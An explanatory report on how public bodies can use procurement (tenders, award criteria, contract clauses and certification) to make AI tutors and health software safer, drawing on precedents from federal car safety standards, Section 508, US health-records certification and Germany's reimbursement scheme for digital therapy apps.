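# Public procurement as a lever for safe AI in schools and health services

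## What is public procurement, and what can a buyer require of an AI vendor?

Public procurement is the rule-bound process by which public bodies choose suppliers and buy goods and services. School districts use it to buy textbooks, and hospitals use it to buy scanners. Both now also use it to buy artificial intelligence, such as tutoring programs, software that flags pupils who are falling behind, and tools that read X-rays or draft doctors' notes. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies the forms on which vendors describe their AI to American governments, and notes that agencies get most of their AI from private companies, often without learning what data went into training it. When an agency buys AI, it must decide based on what the vendor tells it. This is also when the vendor most wants something from the agency, which is why people who want safer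 AI have taken an interest in procurement.

### One purchase from start to finish

Tolleson Union High School District in Arizona issued a tender called *Artificial Intelligence Supported Tutoring Service*, with bids due in April 2026. The district wanted frequent, regular AI-supported tutoring sessions for every pupil about to enter ninth grade. A district buying such a service can make different safety requests of vendors at each stage of the purchase.

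Procurement starts with defining the need. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a non-profit that advises governments on buying, tells public bodies to begin with the problem and to accept that AI may not be the best answer. For an AI tutor, the safety questions at this stage are whether pupils will use it alone or with a teacher in the room, and whether its scores will stay with the teacher or help decide who enters an advanced class. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* classifies placement and grading as high-risk uses that call for a fuller review before purchase. Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, staff first decide whether to deploy the AI at all, and only then whether a particular vendor's system is acceptable.

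Next the district consults the market, usually through a request for information, which does not commit it to buy. England's Department for Education did this in February 2026, when it asked suppliers in *AI Tutoring Tools for Education* (2026) what stood in the way of safe tutoring tools and how they and the government could work together on safeguarding and evidence. An American district could ask each vendor how it tests the tutor's replies to a child who mentions self-harm, and what the latest test found. If no vendor has an answer, the district finds that out before it writes a requirement that nobody can meet. It can also try a product on a small scale. According to Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026), Sumner County Schools in Tennessee ran an AI literacy tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, before deciding to keep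 it.

The specification is the buyer's written statement of what the product must do. For the tutor, it might require alerting a named member of staff when a pupil appears to be at risk, and limit the subjects the tutor will discuss. It can also set data rules. Stateline reports that Allentown School District in Pennsylvania requires chat logs to remain its exclusive property and bars vendors from selling student data or training models on it. A specification has to describe behaviour rather than a favourite product. *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that, under US rules for spending federal grants, a buyer may not name a brand and refuse an equal alternative.

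When excluding and selecting bidders, a buyer checks whether the company can do the job and whether there is a reason to keep it out. In the UK, Welsh Government guidance on the Procurement Act 2023 limits these "conditions of participation" to a supplier's legal and financial capacity and its technical ability, and buyers must judge them separately from the bid. Financial checks matter for safety because a bankrupt vendor cannot fix a dangerous fault. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a school chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. Buyers can also require experience. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a British research competition of April 2026, required bidders to have three or four partner schools and a product already in use with secondary-age pupils outside the laboratory.

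Bids that survive go on to scoring. Award criteria are the weighted factors on which the buyer compares them, and the weights can undo a safety requirement without anyone intending it. Suppose the district scores two tutors out of 100 on each factor:

| Factor | Weight | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40% | 95 | 50 |
| Teaching quality | 30% | 90 | 75 |
| Safety | 30% | 20 | 85 |
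| Weighted total | | 71 | 68 |

Tutor A wins despite its poor safety score because its low price makes up the difference. A buyer can prevent this with a minimum threshold, which is a score or condition that a bid must meet on one criterion, however well it does on the others. With a minimum of 60 on safety, Tutor A would be eliminated whatever its price. Capistrano Unified School District in California used a threshold when it went out to tender for an AI teaching tool. It would consider only products certified by 1EdTech, an education technology standards body, and it scored those on weighted criteria. A threshold excludes only products that fail its specific requirement. Capistrano gave compliance, interoperability and data privacy as its reasons for requiring the certificate, and a product can satisfy all of those and still give a child bad advice.

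UK buyers must publish their criteria and the relative importance of each. In some procedures they may add detail later, but the Welsh Government advises that adding or removing a pass/fail test midway is unlikely to be lawful. A buyer who discovers a hazard during vendors' demonstrations therefore cannot simply add a new pass/fail test for it.

A buyer can enforce a vendor's promises through the contract if they are written into it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends clauses on independent audit, deadlines for reporting data breaches, limits on the use of pupils' data, and termination for material failures. A district might also require the tutor to pass an acceptance test in the district's own classrooms before it pays. How much a buyer can negotiate depends on the product. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers of off-the-shelf software to compare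 the vendor's standard licence with their needs and find the gaps, whereas buyers of customised software can write in their own requirements. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* provide ready-made wording, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for the rest.

American states have made little use of this opportunity. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) examines AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77% of their provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3% as concerned with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one good clause can matter more than many routine ones. The harm is clearer in Michigan, where the state's unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud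 between 2013 and 2015. The Federation found no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent performance audits in the $52 million contract for MiDAS or the $78 million contract for its replacement. An audit clause might have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate sooner, if state officials had used it.

Contract management begins once the product is in use. The vendor can replace the model inside an AI tutor after purchase, so a test passed in August may be a poor guide to how the tutor performs in January. The district can require notice of each model update and a repeat of the acceptance test. It can also carry out post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring the tutor's errors and effects while pupils use it. Small contracts tend to go without these checks. A British government notice of October 2025 covers a £112,320 contract in a programme of AI tools for education.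 The buyer set no key performance indicators (measures for judging the supplier), giving the reason that the contract was worth less than £5 million.

Exit is the last stage, and the district has to plan for it before signing. It needs the right to end the contract if the tutor proves unsafe, its records in a format another product can read, and certified deletion of the data the vendor holds. Without those rights, a district that has lost confidence in a tutor may keep it through another school year because leaving costs too much.

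### How buying differs from regulating

A regulator can ban a product for everyone and punish a company that sells it anyway, while a school district can only decline to buy it. An AI tutor that one district rejects stays on sale to neighbouring districts and to parents, and the district's own pupils may still use it at home. Unlike a regulator, though, the district doesn't have to prove that a product is unlawful, or even poor, only that another bid did better on the published criteria. It can also require more than the law does. For example, where privacy law allows a vendor some reuse of pupils' data, a contract can prohibit it.

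Some advocates of purchasing conditions also support prohibiting certain uses of AI. The Federation of American Scientists presents its school guardrails as an alternative to both a ban and unregulated adoption. Its memo also calls on states to prohibit or strictly limit facial recognition in schools and software that predicts pupils' misconduct, because safeguards at the point of purchase cannot deal with those risks on their own.

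A public buyer also faces legal limits that a private company does not. In the UK, award criteria must relate to the subject-matter of the contract. The district's British counterpart could award points for how a tutor responds to a distressed child, but would struggle to justify points for the vendor's conduct in an unrelated business. Under the UK Government's *Guidance on Covered Procurement Objectives*, factors may also qualify if they concern how a supplier produces, maintains or delivers what it sells, which would seem to cover how a developer tested the model behind the tutor.

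Criteria must also be proportionate to the nature, complexity and cost of the contract. The Welsh Government gives the example of stationery, for which a long list of criteria would be excessive. A buyer can more easily justify requiring an independent safety audit for an AI tutor that thousands of children will use than for a quiz app that one department wants for a term. Similarly, the American rules on federal grants bar buyers from placing "unreasonable requirements" on firms that want to compete.

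Buyers must also treat bidders equally, applying the same conditions, deadlines and criteria to all of them. The UK Government gives the example of a new company that lacks a required certificate. The buyer may not excuse the company from the requirement but, if the tender documents allow it, may let the company compete on condition that it obtains the certificate by the time of award. These rules allow a public body to demand serious evidence of safety, as long as it asks this of every bidder, says so at the outset, and limits the demand to what it is buying.

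### Schools and health services buy differently

Much of the software in schools never goes through the process described above. Thousands of American districts negotiate separately with vendors, and they use far more tools than they put out to tender. Stateline cites a report by Instructure, the company behind the Canvas learning platform, which found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, while pupils and teachers used an average of four. Some tools are free, and a teacher can start using one by ticking a box to accept the vendor's terms of use, which then take the place of a negotiated contract. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* urges districts to check those terms for data ownership, liability and what happens after misuse or a breach.

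Paid tools can also cost too little to trigger the formal rules. A district spending federal grant money can generally make purchases of up to $15,000 without seeking competing quotes, and needs a formal, publicly advertised competition only above $350,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI tutor priced at $10 per pupil would cost $14,000 for 1,400 pupils, which is under the first limit. One way to bring free and teacher-chosen products back under a district's control is to block unapproved AI products from its network, as Chicago's school system began doing in December 2025.

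Health services buy through larger bodies. In England these are mostly NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals; elsewhere an insurer may decide whether to pay for a product on behalf of all its members. Regulators treat some clinical software as a medical device, so a hospital may be choosing among products that have already passed an outside check, which a school choosing an AI tutor can seldom rely on. Health buyers also rely heavily on framework agreements, which are lists of pre-approved suppliers and terms from which many public bodies can buy. (Ontario calls this a vendor of record arrangement.) A trust that buys from a framework does not have to repeat the whole competition. Every trust that uses the list is therefore affected by the safety conditions it sets for entry and by any it leaves out. American states use a similar arrangement called cooperative purchasing, where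 one state negotiates a contract that others adopt, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that it can lock many governments into the same poor terms.

Reliable figures for AI spending are scarce in both sectors. For schools, the commonly cited figure comes from Grand View Research, a market research firm, which estimates US revenue from AI in education at about $2.5 billion in 2025 and expects it to exceed $15 billion by 2033. These are estimates of vendors' sales rather than records of what school districts paid. Totals for all education technology are no more reliable. Grand View estimates the US market at almost $48 billion in 2024, while Education Week's *Tech Purchasing* page puts school spending at $30 billion. The NHS spends about £30 billion a year on outside products and services, including about £25 billion through framework agreements, but that total does not separate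 out AI.

Individual contracts give a more reliable sense of scale. The Federation of American Scientists calculates a median value of about $1 million for more than 600 state AI contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, had collected by 2023. The UK Government offers £300,000 each to up to eight companies in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. These sums are modest for a company that trains large AI models, but they may be decisive for a small firm that builds a tutor on top of one.

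### Three ways a purchase could make AI safer

The most direct approach is screening. If a school district turns down an AI tutor that fails its safety threshold, its pupils never use that tutor at school. Screening doesn't depend on other buyers cooperating or the vendor changing anything, but the district needs a test that separates safe products from unsafe ones, and staff who can tell whether a vendor has met it. Screening protects only the district's own pupils.

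Purchasing could also change the products vendors sell to other buyers. A software company would rather maintain one version of its product than several, so if enough buyers demand an alert for pupils at risk, the cheapest response may be to add it to the standard product. Districts that never asked for the alert would then benefit too. The Federation of American Scientists uses this reasoning to argue that consistent statewide standards would lower vendors' costs and push them to compete on privacy and fairness testing. The argument depends on buyers asking for the same thing and bringing enough business to justify the expense. If one small district makes an unusual demand, a vendor can build a special version or decline to bid.

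One buyer's work can also produce information that others can use. Britain is attempting this with AI tutors. Its tutoring programme pays companies to help develop a quality standard as well as prototypes. In the July 2026 award notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised to share the standard and the lessons learned with other suppliers through an online "Reading Room". The companies keep ownership of the prototypes. The Department for Education (2026) is separately putting £23 million into a four-year programme to test school technology, including AI tools, and produce evidence of what works.

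Information from vendors is easier to gather but less reliable. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors 23 open questions about their systems and keeps a registry of the completed forms. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 of these forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Government staff wanted to use the forms to check risk, but vendors often treated them as marketing, and the answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete, not whether they were accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues still saw the forms as a useful way to start a conversation with a vendor, to be followed by testing or an outside evaluation.

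## When have government purchasing rules made technology safer?

Governments attached safety conditions to their purchases long before AI. The US federal government did so with cars in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, with office technology from 1998, and with medical records software from 2009. Officials measured some of the results, but the effect of the purchasing rules themselves is harder to isolate, because vendors faced other pressures to make the same changes and, in the case of cars, a law covering every buyer soon followed.

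### Safety devices on federal cars

Ships, trains and aircraft all had federal safety standards by 1926, but cars had almost none until 1966 (Rothberg, *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program*, 1976). Legislators started with the cars that the government bought. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) allowed federal agencies to buy a passenger vehicle only if it had the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, chose to require. The GSA had a year to publish its standards, and carmakers then had a year and 90 days before the standards took effect.

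The GSA published *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* in June 1965, and it came into force in September 1966, in time for the 1967 models. Carmakers could ignore it if they were willing to lose federal orders. But in 1966 Congress gave the government power over the design of every new car, and required the first national standards by 31 January 1967, based on existing standards. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traces 16 of the 22 original national standards for passenger cars to the GSA's purchasing standards, including those for brakes, tyres, mirrors, door latches, seat anchorages and fuel tanks. Because the deadline was so close, the new regulator rewrote the GSA's standard on steering columns as a national one.

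The purchasing rules therefore gave the regulator a set of requirements that carmakers had already studied. The industry supported nearly all of them. In January 1967, Ford complained mainly about the time allowed to comply.

Whether the purchasing rules changed cars before the law did is less clear. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a review for the national regulator, gives dates for three features whose national standards grew out of the GSA's:

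| Feature | 1967 models | 1968 models | 1969 models | National standard in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual brake circuits | Most cars | Most cars | Most cars | January 1968 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | All GM, Chrysler and American Motors cars | All cars | All cars | January 1968 |
| Head restraints | 3% | 12% | 88% | January 1969 |

Dual brake circuits leave a driver with some braking power if one hydraulic line leaks. Only 7% of 1964 and 1965 models had them, but most 1967 models did. Those were the first cars the GSA's rules covered, so the first two features look like successes for purchasing. Head restraints do not look like a success, because the GSA required them on federal cars from October 1967 but only 12% of 1968 models had them. The big increase came when the national standard took effect. Apparently carmakers fitted them for the government and left them off most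 other cars.

Even the steering column may have had little to do with the GSA. Bunch and Kubacki report that manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing it before the national standard. Carmakers also faced other pressures. About 30 states required front seat belts in new cars by the 1966 model year, and the Federal Highway Administration's history of the period describes how congressional hearings and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to car design. In the same years carmakers softened the middle and lower parts of the dashboard, which no national standard ever covered. Kahane estimates that this change cut deaths among unbelted front passengers in frontal crashes by 16%.

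There is good evidence that the required features saved lives. Before 1967 the steering column was in effect a rigid pole pointing at the driver's chest, while the new one collapsed on impact. Kahane compared driver deaths with passenger deaths in the same kind of crash, since a better steering column should help only the driver. In frontal crashes of 1966 models, 2,119 drivers and 1,048 passengers died, a ratio of 2.02 to 1. For 1968 models, 2,573 drivers and 1,463 passengers died, a ratio of 1.76 to 1, which is 13% lower. A second comparison, with drivers who died in side and rear impacts, gave 11%. Kahane averaged the two to get 12%, and estimated that the new column would save about 1,300 lives a year once every car had it.

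Head restraints did less than their designers hoped, partly because an adjustable restraint met the standard if it was tall enough when raised, but in the 1970s people left three-quarters of them down. Adjustable restraints still reduced drivers' injuries in rear impacts by about 10%, compared with 17% for restraints built into the seat.

Congress's auditor, GAO, assessed the standards together in 1976. Using crash records from North Carolina and New York, it found 15 to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966 to 1968 models than in older ones, and 25 to 30% fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. It estimated that the standards had saved about 28,000 lives by 1974 and cost car buyers about $7 billion. For this estimate, GAO assumed that North Carolina's crashes were typical of the nation's. The estimate also combines the effects of the purchasing rules, the state seat-belt laws and the national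 standards, so it cannot show how many of those lives the GSA's rules saved.

After the national standards arrived, the GSA stopped setting stricter ones for its own cars. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, recommended in *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970) that the GSA "again undertake" advanced standards for government cars, above the legal minimum. It also wanted the transport department to learn from the GSA's experience before raising the standards for everyone. Together, these steps would have made the federal fleet a permanent testing ground. But the GSA was not an especially attractive customer. Walberg (1968) reported in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet* that the law capped what the GSA could pay for a new sedan at $1,500 and that the agency was short of bids.

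### The order for cars with airbags

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried something like this with airbags in the 1980s. By then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had largely given up writing new rules and concentrated on recalling defective cars, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. Carmakers had resisted airbags for years. The GSA and NHTSA together ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with driver's airbags. Ford was the only company to bid. The Defense Department took another 300, and the Los Angeles Times article *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987) reports a further federal order for 1,500 cars at $12 million, or about $8,000 per car.

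The order led to a product that other customers could also buy. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper on the design, describes how Ford adapted a 1981 experimental system for the Tempo and its sister model, the Topaz, and offered it to commercial fleets. Several insurance companies bought Tempos for their own staff.

It also produced evidence from real roads. In a 1989 letter, NHTSA reported on these cars and on 539 police cars that it had fitted with airbags. The airbags had inflated in 167 crashes, and no driver had suffered a severe or critical injury. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as about 2%, and there was no matched group of cars without airbags for comparison. But NHTSA knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should, and of only two that had gone off without a crash, which answered the fear that airbags would often fail or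 go off at random.

Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) dates the decisive rule to 11 July 1984, before the government received its Tempos, so the federal order should not be credited with putting airbags in every car. The rule required airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989. Carmakers could have complied with belts alone, so the order may have mattered by showing that a manufacturer could build airbags into an ordinary small car. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) describes Chrysler making airbags standard on six lines of car as the deadline approached. Chrysler had to satisfy the law and also had a competitor that already sold airbags, and the record does not show how much each mattered.

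### Accessible technology under Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, in its present form since 1998, requires federal agencies to use technology that people with disabilities can use. It covers websites, documents, software and hardware such as public kiosks. Unlike the national car standards, it places the duty on the agency rather than the manufacturer. If an agency buys software that a blind employee cannot operate, the agency breaks the law, but the company that sold it does not.

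Agencies depend heavily on what vendors tell them. A vendor usually reports how far its product meets accessibility standards on a form called a Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, which iQuasar's *Accessibility as a "Hard" Requirement* (2026) advises federal contractors to keep up to date. This is self-certification, in which a vendor declares that it meets a standard without an independent test. The NHS in England has used self-certification for a list of suppliers of AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical note. An agency can test the product itself before buying, and the GSA publishes guidance on evaluating vendors' reports, but many agencies have neither the staff nor the time.

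After more than 25 years, the results are poor. The first government-wide assessment found that less than 30% of the most-viewed online content met the standards, according to FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds*. A year later, the figure was 23% for the most-visited public web pages and 20% for internal ones, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. In the assessment for the 2025 financial year, agencies averaged 1.96 on a five-point scale. GSA's *Accessibility Conformance Outcomes* sorts 60 agencies into five groups by score, with 35 in the bottom two groups and eight in the top one. Large agencies did no better than small ones. Common faults included images without a text description and text too faint against its background, which a simple check could have caught.

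Agencies that tested more of their technology tended to report lower scores, so a high score may only mean that an agency tested little. The GSA also changed its questions in 2025 and had fewer respondents, which makes comparisons between years unreliable. Much of what agencies tested was web pages and documents, many of which their own staff write. They largely neglected software and hardware, which they are most likely to buy from vendors. The assessments are therefore strong evidence that agencies break the rule, but weaker evidence about vendors' products. They cannot show whether commercial software would be even less accessible without Section 508.

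The federal government's Section 508 assessments show that a purchasing rule achieves little when nobody checks compliance. GSA's *Executive Summary* of the 2025 assessment says that about half of agencies do not routinely test their technology for accessibility. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) notes that agencies' purchasing practices had improved, but the government was still failing its legal obligations to make technology accessible. GSA has asked Congress to clarify the law and strengthen its enforcement, according to FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*.

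### Paying for certified medical records

In 2009, as part of that year's economic stimulus, the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered payments to hospitals and doctors who adopted electronic health records and showed "meaningful use" of them. Doctors and hospitals chose and bought the software themselves, but they qualified for the payments only if it was certified, so vendors had a strong reason to get their products certified.

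Certification was stricter than anything in Section 508. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, a vendor had to attest that its software met the government's criteria and then pass a test by an accredited, independent certifying body. Among other things, the software had to use standard drug codes and let a doctor transfer patients' data to another vendor's system.

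American hospitals and medical practices moved to electronic records in large numbers in the years that followed. Some would have done so anyway, since computers were getting cheaper and many hospitals had already started, but the payments gave them a reason to do it sooner. The certificate would have had much less effect without the payments, and a school district that certifies AI tutors without paying for them should expect a smaller one. Adoption is also a poor measure of safety, because a hospital that adopts electronic records software with a faulty drug-interaction check may put its patients at greater risk.

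That risk was central to the case against eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American vendors of health records software. The test required the software to handle standardised drug codes. According to the Justice Department, the company typed just the 16 tested codes into the software instead of programming it to retrieve any code from a complete database. The product passed, but doctors could not rely on it for other drugs. The government also alleged that the software did not accurately record users' actions, reliably record orders for scans or, in some situations, reliably check for dangerous drug combinations.

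In May 2017 eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million, without any finding of liability. Three founders shared responsibility for paying almost all of it, and a developer and two project managers paid smaller sums separately. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its product. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), a law firm's analysis, suggests that some of the alleged faults arguably read like "hyper-technical critiques". That is a fair point about a long list of software defects, since all complex software has some, but it does not account for the 16 codes, which the government described as a deliberate way to pass the test.

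The certifying body had not caught the problem. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the lawsuit. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. His share was about $30 million. The legal argument depended on federal payments to doctors. By misrepresenting its software, the company had allegedly caused doctors to claim money they were not entitled to.

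The settlement gave customers some of the protections that a careful buyer might have put in the original contract. For five years the company had to pay an outside organisation to review its quality controls and report every six months. The company also had to warn customers promptly of safety problems, give them updated versions free, and let them move their data to another vendor without a penalty. Getting these terms took a federal lawsuit, and patients had been relying on the software in the meantime.

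### Minimum standards for computer security

Under FedRAMP, which the US government started in 2011, an outside assessor tests a cloud service (software or storage that a vendor runs on its own computers) before agencies use it. The vendor must then keep reporting on its security. Other agencies can rely on the same review instead of repeating it, which reduces the total work, but a small company may find the first review too expensive.

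Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, is less demanding. Some central government contracts require a certificate, which covers five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. A small supplier can afford the ordinary version, but the buyer then relies mainly on the supplier's own answers.

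A fair test of whether either scheme prevents attacks would compare similar companies before and after they had to meet the requirement, much as Kahane compared cars. Counting certificates would not show this, because companies that seek one may already be more careful than the rest.

### How AI products compare

Carmakers could design to the steering-column standard because it specified a physical test. When a dummy torso struck the column at 15 miles per hour, the force on it could not exceed 2,500 pounds. Some requirements for AI can be almost as definite. A hospital can count how often an AI scribe records the wrong dose, and a school can check whether an AI tutor alerts staff when a pupil mentions self-harm. It is much harder to set a pass mark for the quality of the tutor's advice to that pupil, because two experts may disagree about the same reply and the tutor may reply differently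 next time.

A definite test is still not enough if the vendor knows exactly what is in it. An AI vendor could prepare its product for a published set of questions, much as eClinicalWorks allegedly prepared for 16 drug codes. No one would have to type in the answers, because training on similar questions can have the same effect. Buyers of AI therefore need test cases that the vendor has not seen. They also need checks in ordinary use, because a product can pass its test honestly and still do less in practice, as head restraints did when drivers left them down.

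AI for schools falls furthest short on independent testing. The GovAI Coalition's forms, like the accessibility templates, rely on what vendors say about their own products, and the 1EdTech certificate that Capistrano required does not cover the safety of an AI tutor's advice. Hospitals can rely on a regulator's check when a product counts as a medical device, but no regulator has checked many of the AI tools they buy for office work.

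A model update can also make an AI tutor's test results out of date, whereas a 1968 car kept the steering column its maker had tested. FedRAMP is the closest precedent for dealing with this because the vendor's obligations continue after approval. Continuing obligations for AI would require repeated safety tests and funding for them.

Buying power also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. Ford built an airbag for an order of 5,000 cars, while the head-restraint rule left most of the market unchanged. The difference may be that Ford saw a product it could sell to other fleets. HITECH had far more influence because its payments reached hospitals and doctors across the country. The NHS could have similar influence over clinical AI vendors if its trusts asked for the same things through their shared framework agreements. American school districts are in a much weaker position because they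 mostly buy separately.

Enforcement is uncertain for both. The eClinicalWorks case succeeded because federal money was at stake, the law rewarded a whistleblower, and someone working for a public body knew the software well enough to see what was wrong. A district that buys an AI tutor from its own budget might have only its contract to rely on. Even with a good contract, somebody has to notice the breach. In a school that will probably be a teacher, who would need a simple way to report it and a district office with the authority to withhold payment.

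A purchasing rule that cannot change the whole market can still prepare for a law that does. The GSA's car standards had their widest effect after Congress extended most of them to every new car. This was possible within months because the standards were already written in a form that engineers could test. School districts and hospitals could help their AI requirements become law in the same way by publishing them, along with the test results and the cases in which products failed.

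## What evidence must a digital therapy show before a health system pays for it?

A vendor of medical records software could earn its American certificate by showing that the product performed certain functions, without showing that patients got better. Health systems expect more of a digital therapeutic, which is software meant to treat, manage or prevent a disease and backed by clinical evidence. A typical one is a three-month course of exercises for depression or back pain that a patient follows alone on a phone. If the exercises do nothing, the insurer has wasted its money and the patient has lost three months in which another treatment might have helped.

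Germany was the first country to pay for digital therapies through its statutory health insurance. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe a digital health application, or DiGA, to any of the about 73 million people this insurance covers, and the insurer pays the full cost. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps qualify.

### How an app gets onto the German list

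The manufacturer first needs a CE mark, with which it declares that its product meets European rules for medical devices. According to BfArM's *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?*, an app must belong to one of the two lowest risk classes under those rules, I or IIa, though a 2024 law also admitted some products from the next class, IIb. No outside body checks the manufacturer's declaration for most class I devices, so a buyer learns little from the mark alone. The patient must also use the app. Software that only supports doctors' decisions does not qualify, according to *International practices in health technology assessment and public financing*.

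BfArM then checks data protection, information security, ease of use and interoperability, meaning whether the app can exchange data with other systems such as the patient's electronic record. Since January 2025 manufacturers have also needed a security certificate based on a guideline from the federal cybersecurity office. *DiGA-Report 2025*, which Meskendahl and Bachmann wrote for the manufacturers' association, objects that this certificate stretches an application from three months to at least nine. It adds that the guideline's automatic log-outs force patients to sign in several times a day, which could put off people with cognitive impairments. The manufacturers have an interest in lighter rules, but patients do lose the medical benefit of a treatment when a security measure stops them using it.

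The manufacturer must also prove a "positive healthcare effect". According to Sippli, Deckert and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*, this can be either a medical benefit or a patient-relevant improvement of structures and processes. A medical benefit means better health, better quality of life, a shorter illness or longer survival. The second option covers nine kinds of effect, including easier access to care, better adherence to treatment and greater knowledge of one's own illness. A diabetes app could therefore qualify by helping patients follow their treatment plan, without proof that their blood sugar fell. Manufacturers rarely use the second option. Sippli and colleagues counted 29 primary outcomes (the main results a study sets out to measure), of which 28 were medical benefits.

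The study behind the claim must take place in Germany and compare people who use the app with people who don't, but who receive the kind of care patients get in practice. The study may look back at existing records, but BfArM recommends a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to use the app or not by chance so that the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Once the application is complete, BfArM has three months to decide. It can refuse the app, list it permanently, or list it provisionally. Provisional listing is for apps in the two lowest risk classes with promising but incomplete evidence. The manufacturer then has 12 months to finish its trial, which BfArM can extend to 24 months in total. During that time, doctors can prescribe the app and insurers must pay for it. If the manufacturer does not provide the evidence, the app should come off the list. A class IIb app cannot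 use this route and must prove its benefit before insurers pay for it.

Most applications are withdrawn or rejected. By 3 December 2025 BfArM had received 240, of which 186 were for provisional listing. Manufacturers withdrew 127 before a decision, and BfArM rejected 28. It listed 73, later removed 16 of them, and was still considering 12. Some manufacturers may have reapplied with a better application, but the number of withdrawals suggests that the assessment is a real obstacle.

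### Paying before the proof arrives

The manufacturer sets its own price for the first year, whether or not it has proved a benefit. A price negotiated with the insurers applies from the thirteenth month, but the two sides cannot negotiate it until the trial has ended. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers, describes the consequences in its annual report to parliament:

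| Situation | What insurers pay |
|---|---|
| First 12 months, with or without proof | The manufacturer's price, with caps for some widely used apps |
| From month 13, benefit proved | The negotiated price, or one set by an arbitration board |
| From month 13, trial still running | The manufacturer's price, with the excess repayable later |
| App removed without proof | Nothing more. The manufacturer owes back payments made since month 13 but keeps the first year's |

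The caps apply only after an app's first 2,000 uses, and apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt from them.

By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, of which 58 remained, 48 permanently and 10 provisionally. Only 14 of the 74 had proof of benefit when they were first listed. BfArM removed seven apps in 2025, the most in any year, and added six. Patients had activated about 1.6 million prescriptions since 2020, which cost insurers around €400 million, including more than €170 million in 2025.

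Manufacturers and insurers draw opposite conclusions from these figures. Of the 50 completed provisional listings, 34 became permanent. Meskendahl and Bachmann present this success rate of nearly 70% as proof that the trial year works. GKV-Spitzenverband stresses the 16 removals and adds that one in five of the 34 successful apps became permanent only with restrictions on its original scope. The 16 removals are not in themselves a fault in the scheme, since a trial period that every app passed would be pointless. Insurers paid almost €8 million in first-year fees for apps that BfArM later removed, a fairly small sum at about 2% of all spending on DiGAs.

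For the 40 apps with a negotiated price by the end of 2025, manufacturers had originally charged an average of €552, more than twice the negotiated average of €227. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers paid €56 million above the negotiated prices in apps' first years, which they cannot recover, and another €63 million in later months, which manufacturers are supposed to repay. Manufacturers say that their prices have to cover the cost of trials and certificates. *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026), the response from the medical technology association BVMed, objects that the insurers look at cost in isolation, when the apps are part of a patient's wider care.

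Repayment depends on the manufacturer staying in business. BfArM provisionally listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, in October 2022, and insurers paid €690 for each prescription. After 24 months BfArM removed it because it considered the benefit unproved. The manufacturer went to court, and an interim order put the app back on the list. In February 2025, while the case was continuing, the company entered insolvency proceedings. BfArM removed the app again in January 2026 after a higher court's ruling. By then insurers had paid the full price for more than three years, and they may be owed over €10 million that they will probably never recover. Nine DiGA manufacturers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025.

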